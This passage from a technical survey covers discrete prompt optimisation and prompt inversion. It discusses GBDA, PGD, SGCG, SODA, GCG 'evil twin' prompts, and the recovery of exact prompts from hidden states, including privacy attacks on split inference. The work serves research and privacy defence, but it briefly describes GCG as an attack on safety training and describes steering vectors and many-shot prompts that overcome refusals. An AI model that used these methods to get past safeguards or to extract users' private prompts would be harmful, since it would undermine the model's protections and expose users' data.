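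Limiting the search to mixtures doesn't by itself solve the rounding problem. In the toy example, a weight of 0.45 on token 1 and 0.55 on token 0 gives the embedding 0.45. Two such positions bring the loss to zero, but the token with the most weight at both is 0, so the final text is (0, 0) again. A relaxation method therefore also needs a way to discourage or prevent mixtures.

### GBDA and the Gumbel-softmax

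One way is to judge a set of token weights by the real prompts we would get by sampling tokens from it. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach in a method called GBDA. GBDA was designed to find small edits that change a classifier's answer, but it works with any differentiable loss.

One objective treats the weights at each position as probabilities and averages the loss over prompts made by drawing one token per position. In the toy example, giving token 1 a probability of 0.45 at both positions leads to an average loss of 0.495, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) together come up about half the time and both have a high loss. Choosing (1, 0) with certainty gives 0.01, so this objective penalises the mixture that looked perfect before. In general, the average loss is linear in the probabilities at any one position,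 so some hard prompt always does at least as well as any mixture.

The difficulty is that a random draw has no gradient. GBDA gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax. Let θ(v) be an adjustable score for token v, so that its probability is proportional to exp θ(v). To draw a token, add random noise g(v) = −log(−log u) to each score, where u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and pick the token with the highest total. This produces every token with exactly the right probability. The Gumbel-softmax then replaces "pick the highest" with a smooth formula:

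w(v) = exp((θ(v) + g(v)) / T) / Σ exp((θ(u) + g(u)) / T)

Here the sum runs over all tokens u, and T is a temperature. The samples vary smoothly with θ, so the method can average the gradient over a batch of them and update θ by ordinary gradient descent. When T is high, the weights are almost equal. Lowering it far enough puts almost all the weight on one token, so each sample is nearly a real prompt, but the gradients become noisier.

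When the search ends, GBDA draws real tokens from the final probabilities and tests each resulting text. Some of these texts fail even when the search has lowered its loss, because the search ran on near-discrete mixtures rather than real tokens. Guo and colleagues therefore drew up to 100 texts per case and stopped at the first that worked. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) pointed out another reason these texts can fail. A low temperature makes each sample nearly discrete, but it doesn't make the underlying probabilities concentrate on one token. If several tokens remain likely at every position, a draw may combine tokens that don't work together.

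Converting tokens to text can also cause errors. For example, a search may choose "jui" followed by "cy", but when someone types "juicy", the tokeniser may split it into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens changed in this way, with little effect on their results. These changes matter more to someone who needs the exact string, but one can avoid them by sampling again until the text converts back to the same tokens. GBDA also can't insert or delete tokens, so the searcher has to fix the length of the prompt in advance.

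### Projected gradient descent

Geisler and colleagues adjust the weights directly, without random noise, and use two corrections to bring them towards real tokens. Their version of projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and take a step downhill.
2. Move the result to the nearest point on the simplex.
3. If the weight is spread over too many tokens, push it towards fewer.
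4. Take the heaviest token at each position, run the model on that real prompt and save the prompt if it is the best so far.

Step 2 is necessary because a gradient step can leave weights that are negative or don't add up to 1. The projection subtracts the same number from every weight and sets any negative result to zero, choosing the number so that the total is 1. For example, a gradient step might change the weights of three tokens from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.4, −0.1). Subtracting 0.1 and setting the negative result to zero gives (0.7, 0.3, 0), so the last token drops out.

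Step 3 measures the spread of the weights by the Gini index, S = 1 − Σ w(v)². S is zero for a single token and approaches 1 when the weight is spread evenly over many tokens. For (0.7, 0.3, 0) it is 0.42. If the permitted maximum is 0.32, the step moves the weights directly away from the even mixture (0.5, 0.5, 0) until they reach (0.8, 0.2, 0). The limit tightens during the early part of the search, which allows mixtures to be explored before a token has to be chosen.

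In one of Geisler and colleagues' runs, PGD narrowed the options at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10. For a 20-token prompt, that would still leave 10²⁰ combinations, and step 4 tests only one at a time. PGD also chooses the heaviest token at each position separately, as in rounding, so tokens that work well in their mixtures may not work together. They report that many iterations can pass before a better real prompt appears. Because PGD saves the best prompt it has tested, its final answer can't be worse than any earlier one.

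Other updates also keep the weights on the simplex. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) multiplies each weight by exp(−η × its gradient) and then rescales the total to 1. In the example above, the same step would give about (0.58, 0.29, 0.13). The last token would keep some weight, because this update can shrink a weight but never make it exactly zero. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) argues that ordinary projection is a poor fit for probabilities because it measures closeness by squared distance, and favours updates suited to the simplex's geometry. But that paper is about choosing a model's next token. When the aim is to end up with just one token, projection's ability to drop tokens completely is an advantage.

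In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, GBDA and PGD both lowered the loss on data from a hidden prompt, but they returned gibberish. Neither method named the prompt's subject in any of its 20 runs.

### Testing every change on real tokens

Wang, Wang and Shang (2025), in *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations*, argue that GBDA has the wrong target. A searcher wants one good prompt, while GBDA lowers the average loss over a whole distribution of prompts. It also accepts every update, including those that make the loss much worse. Their method, Soft Greedy Coordinate Gradient (SGCG), keeps the token scores and the Gumbel noise but always has a specific real prompt in hand. Each step changes a single position:

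1. Pick a position at random and adjust its scores by the gradient.
2. Draw fresh noise for that position and take the token with the highest total.
3. Run the model on the prompt with that token in place.
4. Keep the new token, scores and noise only if this loss is the lowest among recent candidates. Otherwise, discard them.

The model runs only on real tokens, so nothing is lost in a final discretisation step. As in PEZ, the gradient comes from a straight-through estimator, which here passes it unchanged through the choice of the highest-scoring token. The scores accumulate evidence from the accepted steps. Wang and colleagues present this accumulation as an advantage over methods that round, including PEZ, although PEZ's continuous copy also accumulates past gradients. They didn't test PEZ.

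The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 Large in per cent, averaged over five runs with 16 training examples per class. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) searches over real tokens, using the gradient to suggest replacements and keeping the best one it tries.

| Dataset | FluentPrompt, no fluency reward | Gumbel-softmax | GCG | SGCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 85.0 | 83.9 | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 79.9 | 77.7 | 81.6 | 81.9 |
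| Amazon | 83.3 | 79.4 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 87.1 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 46.9 | 50.1 | 67.0 | 70.8 |
| AGNews | 54.3 | 56.2 | 75.9 | 76.4 |

SGCG came first on five of the six datasets, but its lead over GCG was below one point on three of those five. On a smaller model, OPT-350M, it came first on only three datasets. The results for that model are hard to interpret because the paper gives two accuracies for the Gumbel-softmax method on DBPedia, 76.8% and 54.6%, in what appears to be the same setting. The first is higher than SGCG's 69.3% and the second is lower.

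The clearest finding is that rejecting bad changes helps. When Wang and colleagues stopped rejecting them, accuracy on OPT-350M fell from 88.0% to 75.3% on SST-2 and from 84.0% to 68.1% on Amazon. On IMDB it rose from 71.9% to 74.4%, which they attribute to overfitting by the stricter search. GCG did nearly as well as SGCG on most datasets without using continuous scores. Most of the improvement over the Gumbel-softmax therefore probably comes from testing real prompts, with a smaller contribution from the continuous scores.

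### Relaxation in exact recovery

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods could find a particular hidden text, which classification accuracy doesn't show. They fed random strings of one to ten tokens to TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, and recorded the logits, the scores the model gave to all 50,257 possible next tokens. They then used several methods to search for the string that would reproduce those scores.

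| Method | Strings recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% |
| Gradient descent on free embeddings | 24.6% |
| PEZ | 14.1% |
| GCG | 11.8% |

SODA, their own relaxation method, gives each token an adjustable score and turns the scores into weights with a softmax, using GBDA's formula without the random noise. After every step it takes the highest-scoring tokens and tests them as a real prompt. Distinct inputs are expected to give distinct logits, so a loss of zero means the search has found the original string and can stop. This check produced no false positives in their experiments. Someone who has only a file of responses can't use it, because they don't know the lowest possible loss.

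PEZ did worse than plain gradient descent on the embeddings, so rounding at every step isn't always an improvement. Nor was the relaxation enough to explain SODA's success. With the softmax weights but none of its other features, SODA recovered 23.4% of strings, about the same as the search over free embeddings. The rest came from changes to the optimiser:

| Version of SODA | Strings recovered exactly |
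|---|---|
| Complete | 79.5% |
| Without shrinking the scores at each step | 20.0% |
| Without periodic resets | 44.2% |
| With the optimiser's usual correction for early steps | 45.5% |

SODA shrinks the scores by multiplying each one by 0.9 after every update. This probably matters because a softmax with nearly all its weight on one token gives the others almost no gradient, so an early mistake would be hard to reverse. The resets clear the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, which lets the search change direction suddenly. If that fails, SODA starts again from random scores.

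SODA's recovery rate still fell sharply as strings got longer. It recovered every string of up to three tokens, but only 66.0% of those with eight and 13.6% of those with ten. It did better on ordinary language, recovering 95.7% of excerpts of up to ten tokens from the kind of stories the model was trained on.

The evidence available to the search mattered even more than the search method. When Skapars and colleagues used 25 tokens of the model's text output instead of its logits, SODA's success rate on random strings fell from 79.5% to 3.6%, and PEZ's from 14.1% to 0.9%.

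## Recovered prompts that work but cannot be read

Melamed and colleagues first posted *Prompts have evil twins* in November 2023, under the title *PROPANE*. They took 100 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and had the open chat model Vicuna-7B write 100 documents in response to each. They then searched for another prompt that would make Vicuna give those documents a high probability. They often found one, and it was usually gibberish. They call such a prompt an evil twin because it has much the same effect as the original but people can't understand it.

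Since they knew the true prompt, Melamed and colleagues could also calculate the KL divergence between the two prompts.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

The search used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which other researchers had published as an attack on safety training. The prompt in GCG always consists of real tokens, and each step changes one of them. Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a ten-token prompt has about 320,000 possible single-token changes. Testing them all at every step would take too long, so GCG uses the gradient to choose which ones to test.

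A token has no gradient, but its vector does. As *ADAPT* (2026) explains, looking up a token's row in the embedding matrix gives the same result as multiplying the matrix by a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a 1 at the token's number. Unlike a lookup, a multiplication has a gradient. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position. Replacing token a with token b at that position changes the loss by approximately

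(e(b) − e(a)) · g

One backward pass gives g for every position, and therefore an estimate for every possible swap. GCG then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current prompt.
2. For each position, list the tokens with the lowest estimated loss.
3. Build a batch of candidate prompts, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the list for its position.
4. Run the model on every candidate and continue from the one with the lowest actual loss.

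The toy loss (z₁ + z₂ − 0.9)², with tokens 0 and 1, shows why step 4 is necessary. At (0, 0) the gradient is −1.8 for both positions, so GCG estimates that changing either token to 1 will lower the loss by 1.8. The real drop is only 0.8, but changing the first token gives (1, 0), which has the lowest loss any text can reach. There the gradient is 0.2, so GCG estimates that changing the first token back to 0 will lower the loss by 0.2, but the change raises it from 0.01 to 0.81. The estimate is accurate for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The published algorithm moves to the best candidate even if the current prompt is better, so, as with PEZ, it is worth saving the best prompt found so far.

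These forward passes mean that GCG takes a lot of computing. A step of soft prompt tuning needs only one forward and one backward pass over a batch of examples. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) used GCG to find ten-token prompts that make a model write a given sentence, running the model on 256 candidates at each of up to 50 steps. With a model of 1.4 billion weights, the search took about 600 GPU-hours and produced 2,473 working prompts, or about 15 minutes per prompt. Matching 100 documents instead of one sentence takes even more computing, because the model has to score each candidate on many documents. But GCG needs no conversion to text, so the loss it measures is the loss of the text it returns.

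### How close the twins come

For comparison, Melamed and colleagues showed the documents to GPT-4 and asked for five short prompts that could have produced them. They picked one of the five at random and measured its divergence from the true prompt. They then ran GCG twice, starting once from random tokens and once from GPT-4's suggestion. These are some of the resulting KL divergences (lower is better):

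| True prompt | GPT-4's suggestion | GCG from random tokens | GCG from GPT-4's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| When were atomic weapons first used? | 28.3 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| How can cities become more eco-friendly? | 12.1 | 9.7 | 3.6 |
| Give 5 examples of common family values. | 9.0 | 12.3 | 2.2 |
| I started eating healthier. | 41.8 | 23.8 | 23.9 |
| A request to explain "I see not the waves but the hand of God" | 1.2 | 36.8 | 1.2 |

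The divergence adds up over a whole document, so even the low figures are not negligible. Assuming natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.4 means a typical document is about 80 times as likely under the true prompt as under the twin, and a divergence of 28.3 means it is about two trillion times as likely.

For the question about atomic weapons, GPT-4 suggested "Explain the events of the first ever atomic bombing in Hiroshima in 1945". This is clear English on the right topic, but it asks for an account of an event instead of a date. Starting from random tokens, GCG found a string that begins with "Cuando", Spanish for "when", and contains "nuclear" and most of the Russian word for "use" among fragments of other words. A reader who knew Spanish and Russian might guess the question but couldn't work out its wording.

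A garbled prompt can be closer in meaning to the true prompt than a readable one. For the true prompt "Suggest an interesting book to read", GPT-4 proposed a request for an inspiring book about starting a business, with a divergence of 27.4. GCG turned this into a string that includes "suggest an interesting" and "recomminds" but doesn't mention business, and the divergence fell to 2.5. Given this string, Vicuna recommended *The Alchemist*, as it had under the true prompt.

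Over the 100 prompts, GPT-4's suggestions and GCG from random tokens were about equally good. Starting GCG from GPT-4's suggestion improved on the suggestion in about 92 cases. A soft prompt did better still in 94, as expected given its greater freedom. But the true prompt beat both GPT-4 and GCG in at least 99 cases and the soft prompt in all 100, so the twins are only approximate.

### Transfer to other models

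Melamed and colleagues also tested whether a twin works on models other than the one used to find it. They used Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, and 100 sentences as the true prompts. Twins found on the version with 1.4 billion weights had an average divergence of 21.4 on the version with 6.9 billion, only slightly worse than the 19.7 for twins found on the larger model itself. Twins from the smallest version, with 70 million weights, averaged 28.5. They also give an example of a twin that also worked on Google's Gemini Pro, whose weights are not public.

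A string that works on several models can't depend entirely on the quirks of one. But the Pythia models have the same design and training data, and a divergence of about 20 is a poor match even on the original model. The comparison also has no unrelated prompt as a baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the true prompt's effect the string keeps on the other models.

### Attempts to make the prompts readable

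One way to get more readable text is a fluency penalty, which makes the search pay for unlikely wording:

L(p) = −(1/n) Σ log P(dᵢ | p) − γ log P(p)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the documents, P(p) is the probability the model gives to the prompt as text, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper prints a plus sign before γ, which would reward gibberish, but its description makes clear that gibberish should be penalized.) Melamed and colleagues also tried banning the roughly 15,000 of Vicuna's 32,000 tokens that never appeared in a sample of English text.

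Both changes reduced the number of strange characters, but neither lowered the KL divergence overall. In the first version of the paper, the searches with and without the penalty were about even, at 53 wins to 47. In the later version, the penalty made the match worse. The penalised search did do better on the question about atomic weapons, where it reached a divergence of 0.7, compared with 4.4 without the penalty, and its text included "when atomic weapons" and "used". However, the two searches started from different GPT-4 suggestions, with divergences of 6.3 for the penalised search and 28.3 for the other.

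The lack of improvement is surprising because the true prompt is fluent English and has a divergence of zero. Banning non-English tokens should also have made the search easier, since it shrinks the space of ten-token prompts several hundredfold and would rarely exclude the true prompt. Melamed and colleagues found a trade-off between readability and divergence when they varied γ. That trade-off applies to the prompts GCG finds, and a better search could find prompts that are both readable and low in divergence.

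Bayes' rule suggests a value for γ. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) argues that searches return gibberish because they ignore a prompt's prior probability, meaning how plausible it was before anyone saw the documents. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt p given documents d₁ to dₙ is proportional to P(d₁ | p) × … × P(dₙ | p) × P(p). Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by n gives the penalised loss above with γ = 1/n. For 100 documents, γ is 0.01, the lowest value that Melamed and colleagues tried. For a single document, γ is 1, so the prior matters most when there is little evidence.

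*Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) extends GCG to keep a population of prompts at many fluency penalty strengths, so that the user can later choose a compromise between fluency and activation. The method searches for text that activates a chosen feature inside a model, so there is no true prompt to recover. *ContextBench* (2025) warns that text with a very low fluency loss can be merely repetitive, as in Patel and colleagues' prompts.

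A fluency penalty slightly improves exact recovery when the hidden text is ordinary language. When Skapars and colleagues added one to SODA, the share of strings it recovered exactly rose by 2.4 percentage points on children's stories and 1.1 points on Reddit comments, but fell by 4.2 points on random strings. The drop matters to an auditor because whoever wrote a trigger may have deliberately chosen an unnatural phrase.

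### Why the text is unreadable

Recovered prompts are unreadable partly because the search is imperfect. It missed the true prompt even though that prompt had a lower divergence than almost everything the search returned. In the example about waves and the hand of God, GCG from random tokens ended at a divergence of 36.8, while a readable prompt had a divergence of 1.2. Melamed and colleagues suggest that a better search would change several tokens at once and vary the prompt's length. Fixing the length adds some unnecessary tokens. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 73% of their ten-token prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens each, without changing the model's output.

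The starting point also has a large effect. Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran GCG, with the prior included, on 371 trivia answers using a small Llama model. Starting from random tokens, it still produced gibberish. The text became much more fluent when they started from guesses by a model trained to write a question backwards from its answer. The objective was the same in both runs, so the gibberish in the first must have come largely from the search.

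But too little evidence can also cause unreadable prompts, and a better search won't fix that. In the same trivia experiment, GCG without the prior often found gibberish that made the answer more likely than the real question did. When gibberish has a lower loss than the true prompt, even a perfect search will return gibberish. Melamed and colleagues had 100 documents for each prompt and found that the true prompt nearly always scored better. For one prompt on a Pythia model, they also found that soft prompts got closer to the true prompt as the number of documents grew.

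Nando Tezoh and colleagues' method makes random edits to a prompt and accepts or rejects each one so that, in the long run, it samples prompts in proportion to their probability given the answer. It returns mostly readable questions, but not the original ones. For the answer "Roger Federer", the original question was "who has the maximum number of wimbledon singles title", and the method returned "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". A language model rated the method's questions the most plausible in 329 of the 371 cases. However, the method started from the backwards model's guesses, while the competing methods in that test started from random tokens. Many questions have the same short answer, so even a fluent result may be the wrong question.

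More text from a single response may not help much either. When Skapars and colleagues gave SODA 25 tokens of the model's written output, it recovered 14.8% of random strings of one to three tokens, and 100 tokens raised this only to 16.7%.

Neither explanation accounts for why gibberish works at all. Language models seem able to extract meaning from badly damaged text. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, took short passages, shuffled their words and added exclamation marks. They then used a search similar to GCG to find garbled versions that two models could translate back into the original. Finally, they asked five other models questions about the passages:

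| Text the models received | Correct answers, invented facts | Correct answers, simple maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled passage | 54% | 27% |
| Optimised garbled version | 80% | 54% |

The garbled versions carried information that other models could use, but they kept many of the original words, and the search did much worse when Duan and colleagues excluded those words. This suggests that the models pick out keywords and infer how they fit together. It gives little support to the idea that arbitrary strings have hidden meanings. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes a similar effect without gradient search. Its text, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, is hard for people to read, but in informal tests language models could still use it to answer questions.

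Rakotonirina and colleagues found much the same in their GCG prompts. The last token matters most, and it usually leads naturally into the model's output. Some earlier tokens are keywords. One garbled prompt containing "Phoenix" made the model write about the largest city in Arizona, and replacing that word with "Toronto" changed Arizona to Canada. Ordinary text behaves similarly, since they could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages without changing what the model wrote next. The twins seem more fragile in one respect. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder, the effect was generally larger in the twins than in the true prompts, so most of the odd-looking tokens did affect the output.

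The three explanations fit together. Because models tolerate garbled text, many strings have a fairly low loss, and the unreadable ones vastly outnumber the readable ones. GCG, which changes one token at a time, will probably reach an unreadable one before it reaches the true prompt. More documents make the true prompt more clearly the best answer, and with unlimited data it is the only best answer, but the search may still miss it.

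The model also represents a twin differently from the true prompt. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) studied twins on 17 open models. A simple classifier could reliably tell twins from natural prompts using only a few of a model's internal values. In the instruction-tuned models, the representations of the two prompts were similar in the early layers, became less similar in the middle and converged again in the last few. These were loose twins, with divergences of up to 10, so closer ones might be harder to distinguish.

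## Recovering the exact input from internal states

Many garbled strings can fit a model's responses almost as well as the true prompt does. But someone who has the model's weights and the vectors it computed while processing the prompt can often recover every token of the prompt.

### Who can see internal states

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer produces one vector, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt. In the standard GPT-2, a 20-token prompt gives 20 vectors of 768 numbers at each layer.

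Hidden states normally stay on the machine that runs the model, but in split inference the user's phone or laptop runs the first few layers and sends the resulting states to a server, which runs the rest. The server does most of the computing, and the setup seems to protect privacy because the text never leaves the device. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a server operator who follows the protocol but tries to read the prompts, and who also has the weights of the layers on the user's device. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) studies a similar risk when several participants each run part of a model. Hidden states can also leak from a cache or through an interface that exposes them.

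### Different prompts give different states

Hidden states could only identify a prompt if no other prompt produced the same ones. This isn't obvious, because several operations inside a model discard information. Layer normalisation, for example, gives nearly the same output for a vector and for twice that vector. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same state. Write r(s) for the final-layer vector at the last token of prompt s. Then, with probability 1 over the model's random initial weights,

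s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′)

A function with this property is called injective. The proof makes these assumptions:

- Attention is causal, so the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position.
- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every operation is real-analytic, which means that around each point it equals its Taylor series. Common activation functions such as tanh and GELU qualify.
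- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The argument goes as follows:

1. Take two different prompts and let h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², where θ stands for all the model's weights. The prompts collide exactly where h is zero.
2. Since h is real-analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve has no area.
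3. To rule out "zero everywhere", find one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If they differ in the last token, let the network pass that token's embedding straight through. If they differ earlier, set an attention head to copy the first differing token to the last position.
4. Weights drawn from a density have zero probability of landing on a set with no volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so this also holds for all pairs together.
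5. A training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). Except on a set with no volume, this map is locally invertible. It can stretch or bend a region of weights but can't flatten it, so the trained weights still have a density and still avoid every collision.

One can build a model that gives two different prompts the same internal state, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding, but random initialisation has zero probability of producing such a model. Developers usually train language models with Adam, a more elaborate optimiser than plain gradient descent. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to Adam, but not to training that clips weights or gradients or uses low-precision updates.

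### Searching for collisions

The theorem rules out exact ties, but states could still be so close that rounding errors hide the difference. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and the Pile, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions, defined as states within 0.000001 of each other, in any of six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last.

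They also looked for collisions in the cases where one seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. Google's Gemma 3 1B has a large vocabulary, so this produced about 343 billion pairs, and again none collided. These are still a minute fraction of all possible prompts, so the tests support the theorem but can't prove it on their own.

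### Recovering one token at a time

The theorem guarantees a single right answer but gives no way to find it, and checking all 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts is impossible. Nikolaou and colleagues get around this with an algorithm called SipIt, which relies on causal attention. The first token's state depends only on the first token, so we can identify that token before knowing anything about the rest. The second state depends only on the first two tokens, and so on. SipIt needs the states at every position of one layer, and it works like this:

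1. Start with an empty text.
2. Add a candidate token to the end and run the model up to the observed layer.
3. Compare the state at the new position with the observed state.
4. If they match within a small tolerance, keep the token and move to the next position. Otherwise, try another candidate.

SipIt can confirm each token before moving to the next, so it doesn't have to search over combinations of tokens. In the worst case, it tries the whole vocabulary at each position, which takes T × |V| checks for a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|. For a 20-token GPT-2 prompt, that is 20 × 50,257, or about one million checks.

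### How gradients speed up the search

A million checks still take a long time. When SipIt tried candidates in random order on 20-token prompts, it took an average of 65 minutes per prompt on GPT-2 Small. Using gradients to choose which tokens to try first cut the average to 28 seconds.

For this, SipIt keeps one freely adjustable vector e at the current position, in effect a soft prompt of length one. It feeds e to the model after the tokens already recovered and computes the gradient of

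½ ‖F(e) − h‖²

where F(e) is the state that the model produces and h is the observed state. It moves e a step downhill and then tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest to e. The gradient affects only the order of the candidates, so a misleading gradient costs time but can't cause a wrong answer.

Both versions recovered every token of all 100 prompts, 10 of which were random strings. On larger models, the gradient-guided version tested only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position, roughly 67 tokens for Mistral-7B and 280 for Llama-3.1-8B. Nikolaou and colleagues also adapted PEZ, which rounds to real tokens at every step, to match the same hidden states. This adaptation ran for about 100 minutes per prompt and recovered nothing.

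### Committing to a token only at the end

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, test a search that stays continuous for longer. They also recover one token at a time, using the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small, but they let the adjustable vector move freely for hundreds of steps before testing any real token. They then run the model on each of the tokens nearest to the vector in turn and commit to the first that reproduces the observed state. If none does, they commit to the nearest token.

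They tried several settings on ten-token prompts from C4, a collection of web pages, and from Wikipedia:

| Setting | Text | Maximum steps per token | Maximum candidates | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 10.0% | 11.1 |
| Fast | C4 | 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| Baseline | C4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| High accuracy | C4 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

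They attribute the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the longer list of candidates, but the high-accuracy setting also doubled the number of steps. In a separate test that kept the limit at 2,000 candidates, 2,000 steps gave about 84%, so both changes probably helped. A list of 10,000 candidates is a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the final stage is partly a brute-force search.

On the same 100 prompts, SipIt recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token, while the high-accuracy setting recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. SipIt can stop as soon as it tests the right token, whereas the free search often keeps refining a vector that is already close enough.

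The study's more useful result is a way to tell whether a recovery has failed without knowing the original text. After committing to each token, Słowikowski and Majewski measure how far the model's state is from the observed one and add up these errors along the prompt. For correct recoveries, the total stays around 10⁻¹¹. A wrong token makes it jump, and it keeps rising because every later state depends on the mistake. By the end of the prompt, the totals for successes and failures differ by about ten orders of magnitude. This signal comes from running the model on real tokens, which SipIt also does, although Słowikowski and Majewski present it as an advantage of committing only once. SipIt's recovery has failed if no token in the vocabulary passes its test.

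Recovery failed most often for "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of common words lie close together, so a small error in the adjustable vector can lead to the wrong token. Recovery rarely failed for names, numbers and technical terms, whose embeddings are more isolated. These are counts of failures, though, and common words occur most often, so the failure rates may differ less than the counts do.

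If the explanation is right, a random password may be easier to recover than ordinary prose. SipIt's timings give this some support. On 100-token inputs to GPT-2, it took an average of 107 seconds for random strings and 129 to 146 seconds for natural text.

Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that last-layer hidden states are as sensitive as the text itself, and that even an imperfect recovery can expose a name or a medical term. Their experiments cover only short English prompts and one small model. Nikolaou and colleagues reach the same conclusion and use it to respond to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who argued in 2024 that a model's weights don't contain personal data. They reply that this argument concerns training data, and that anyone who stores or transmits the hidden states of a user's prompt is in effect handling the prompt.

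### Why rounding works here

Fan and colleagues show that plain rounding can be enough. Their method, ActInv, starts from random token embeddings and tunes them all together for 2,000 steps so that the first five layers produce states close to the observed ones. It then rounds each embedding once to the nearest token. On general questions sent to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, 99.9% of the tokens it returned were correct, and it found 99.3% of the tokens in the original prompts. The weakest results were for Falcon3-1B, at 95.7% and 92.3%. On prompts cut to a tenth of their length, ActInv matched SipIt's accuracy in about a sixth of the time.

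A method can recover most tokens but few complete prompts. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) ran a search limited to 32 candidates per position on states from GPT-2's sixth layer. It recovered 94.2% of tokens but only 13.7% of 32-token passages in full. That is close to the 15% expected if token errors were independent (0.942³² ≈ 0.15).

ActInv does what failed so badly for task-tuned soft prompts, so the difference must lie in the target. The toy loss used earlier, (z₁ + z₂ − 0.9)², depends only on the sum of two numbers, so a whole line of soft prompts minimises it. Suppose instead that the hidden text is (1, 0) and that a toy model produces one state per position, z₁ at the first and z₁ + z₂ at the second. Both observed states are then 1, and the loss is

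(z₁ − 1)² + (z₁ + z₂ − 1)²

This is zero only at (1, 0). Gradient descent reaches that point from any start, and rounding changes nothing.

The observed states came from real tokens, so some text must match them exactly. They also contain enough information to rule out most alternatives, since in GPT-2 each position gives 768 observed numbers for 768 unknown ones. By contrast, a soft prompt trained for a task may perform better than any text, and it can lie near almost any text and still perform well, a property called waywardness.

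Fan and colleagues cite the injectivity theorem as the reason ActInv should succeed, but the theorem applies only to real prompts. It doesn't rule out a free vector that produces the right state while lying closer to the wrong token. Słowikowski and Majewski found positions where the vector had converged but the nearest token was wrong. Running the model on the recovered text to check it is therefore worthwhile even when recovering from internal states.

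*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) examines targets that did not come from real tokens. These targets come from activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, for instance to stop it from refusing requests. Real prompts produce only isolated points in the space of possible states, and the paper proves that a steered state is almost surely not one of them.

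In tests on three small models, SipIt recovered the prompts from normal states but couldn't match even the first token from steered states. When Mishra and colleagues chose the nearest token anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it would without steering. Similarly, rounding a task-tuned soft prompt often returns the text that training started from, which doesn't produce the learned behaviour.

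The proof rules out only an exact match between states. In one of the models, prompts with 32 or more worked examples also overcame refusals, although they moved the hidden states further from the steered ones. A text can therefore have an effect similar to a steering vector's without producing the same states, and this may also be true of soft prompts.

### Limited precision

In the theorem, states are real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers store them in a limited number of bits, so some long prompts must share a state. The last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so specifying each token takes about 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states.

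*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) describes a case in which two sequences differ only in how often the last token repeats. As the sequences get longer, their last-token states move closer together, until the difference is too small for the computer to represent.

These problems affect recovery that uses only the last state. SipIt uses the state at every position and has already recovered the preceding tokens, so at each position it only has to distinguish between the tokens in the vocabulary, however long the prompt is.

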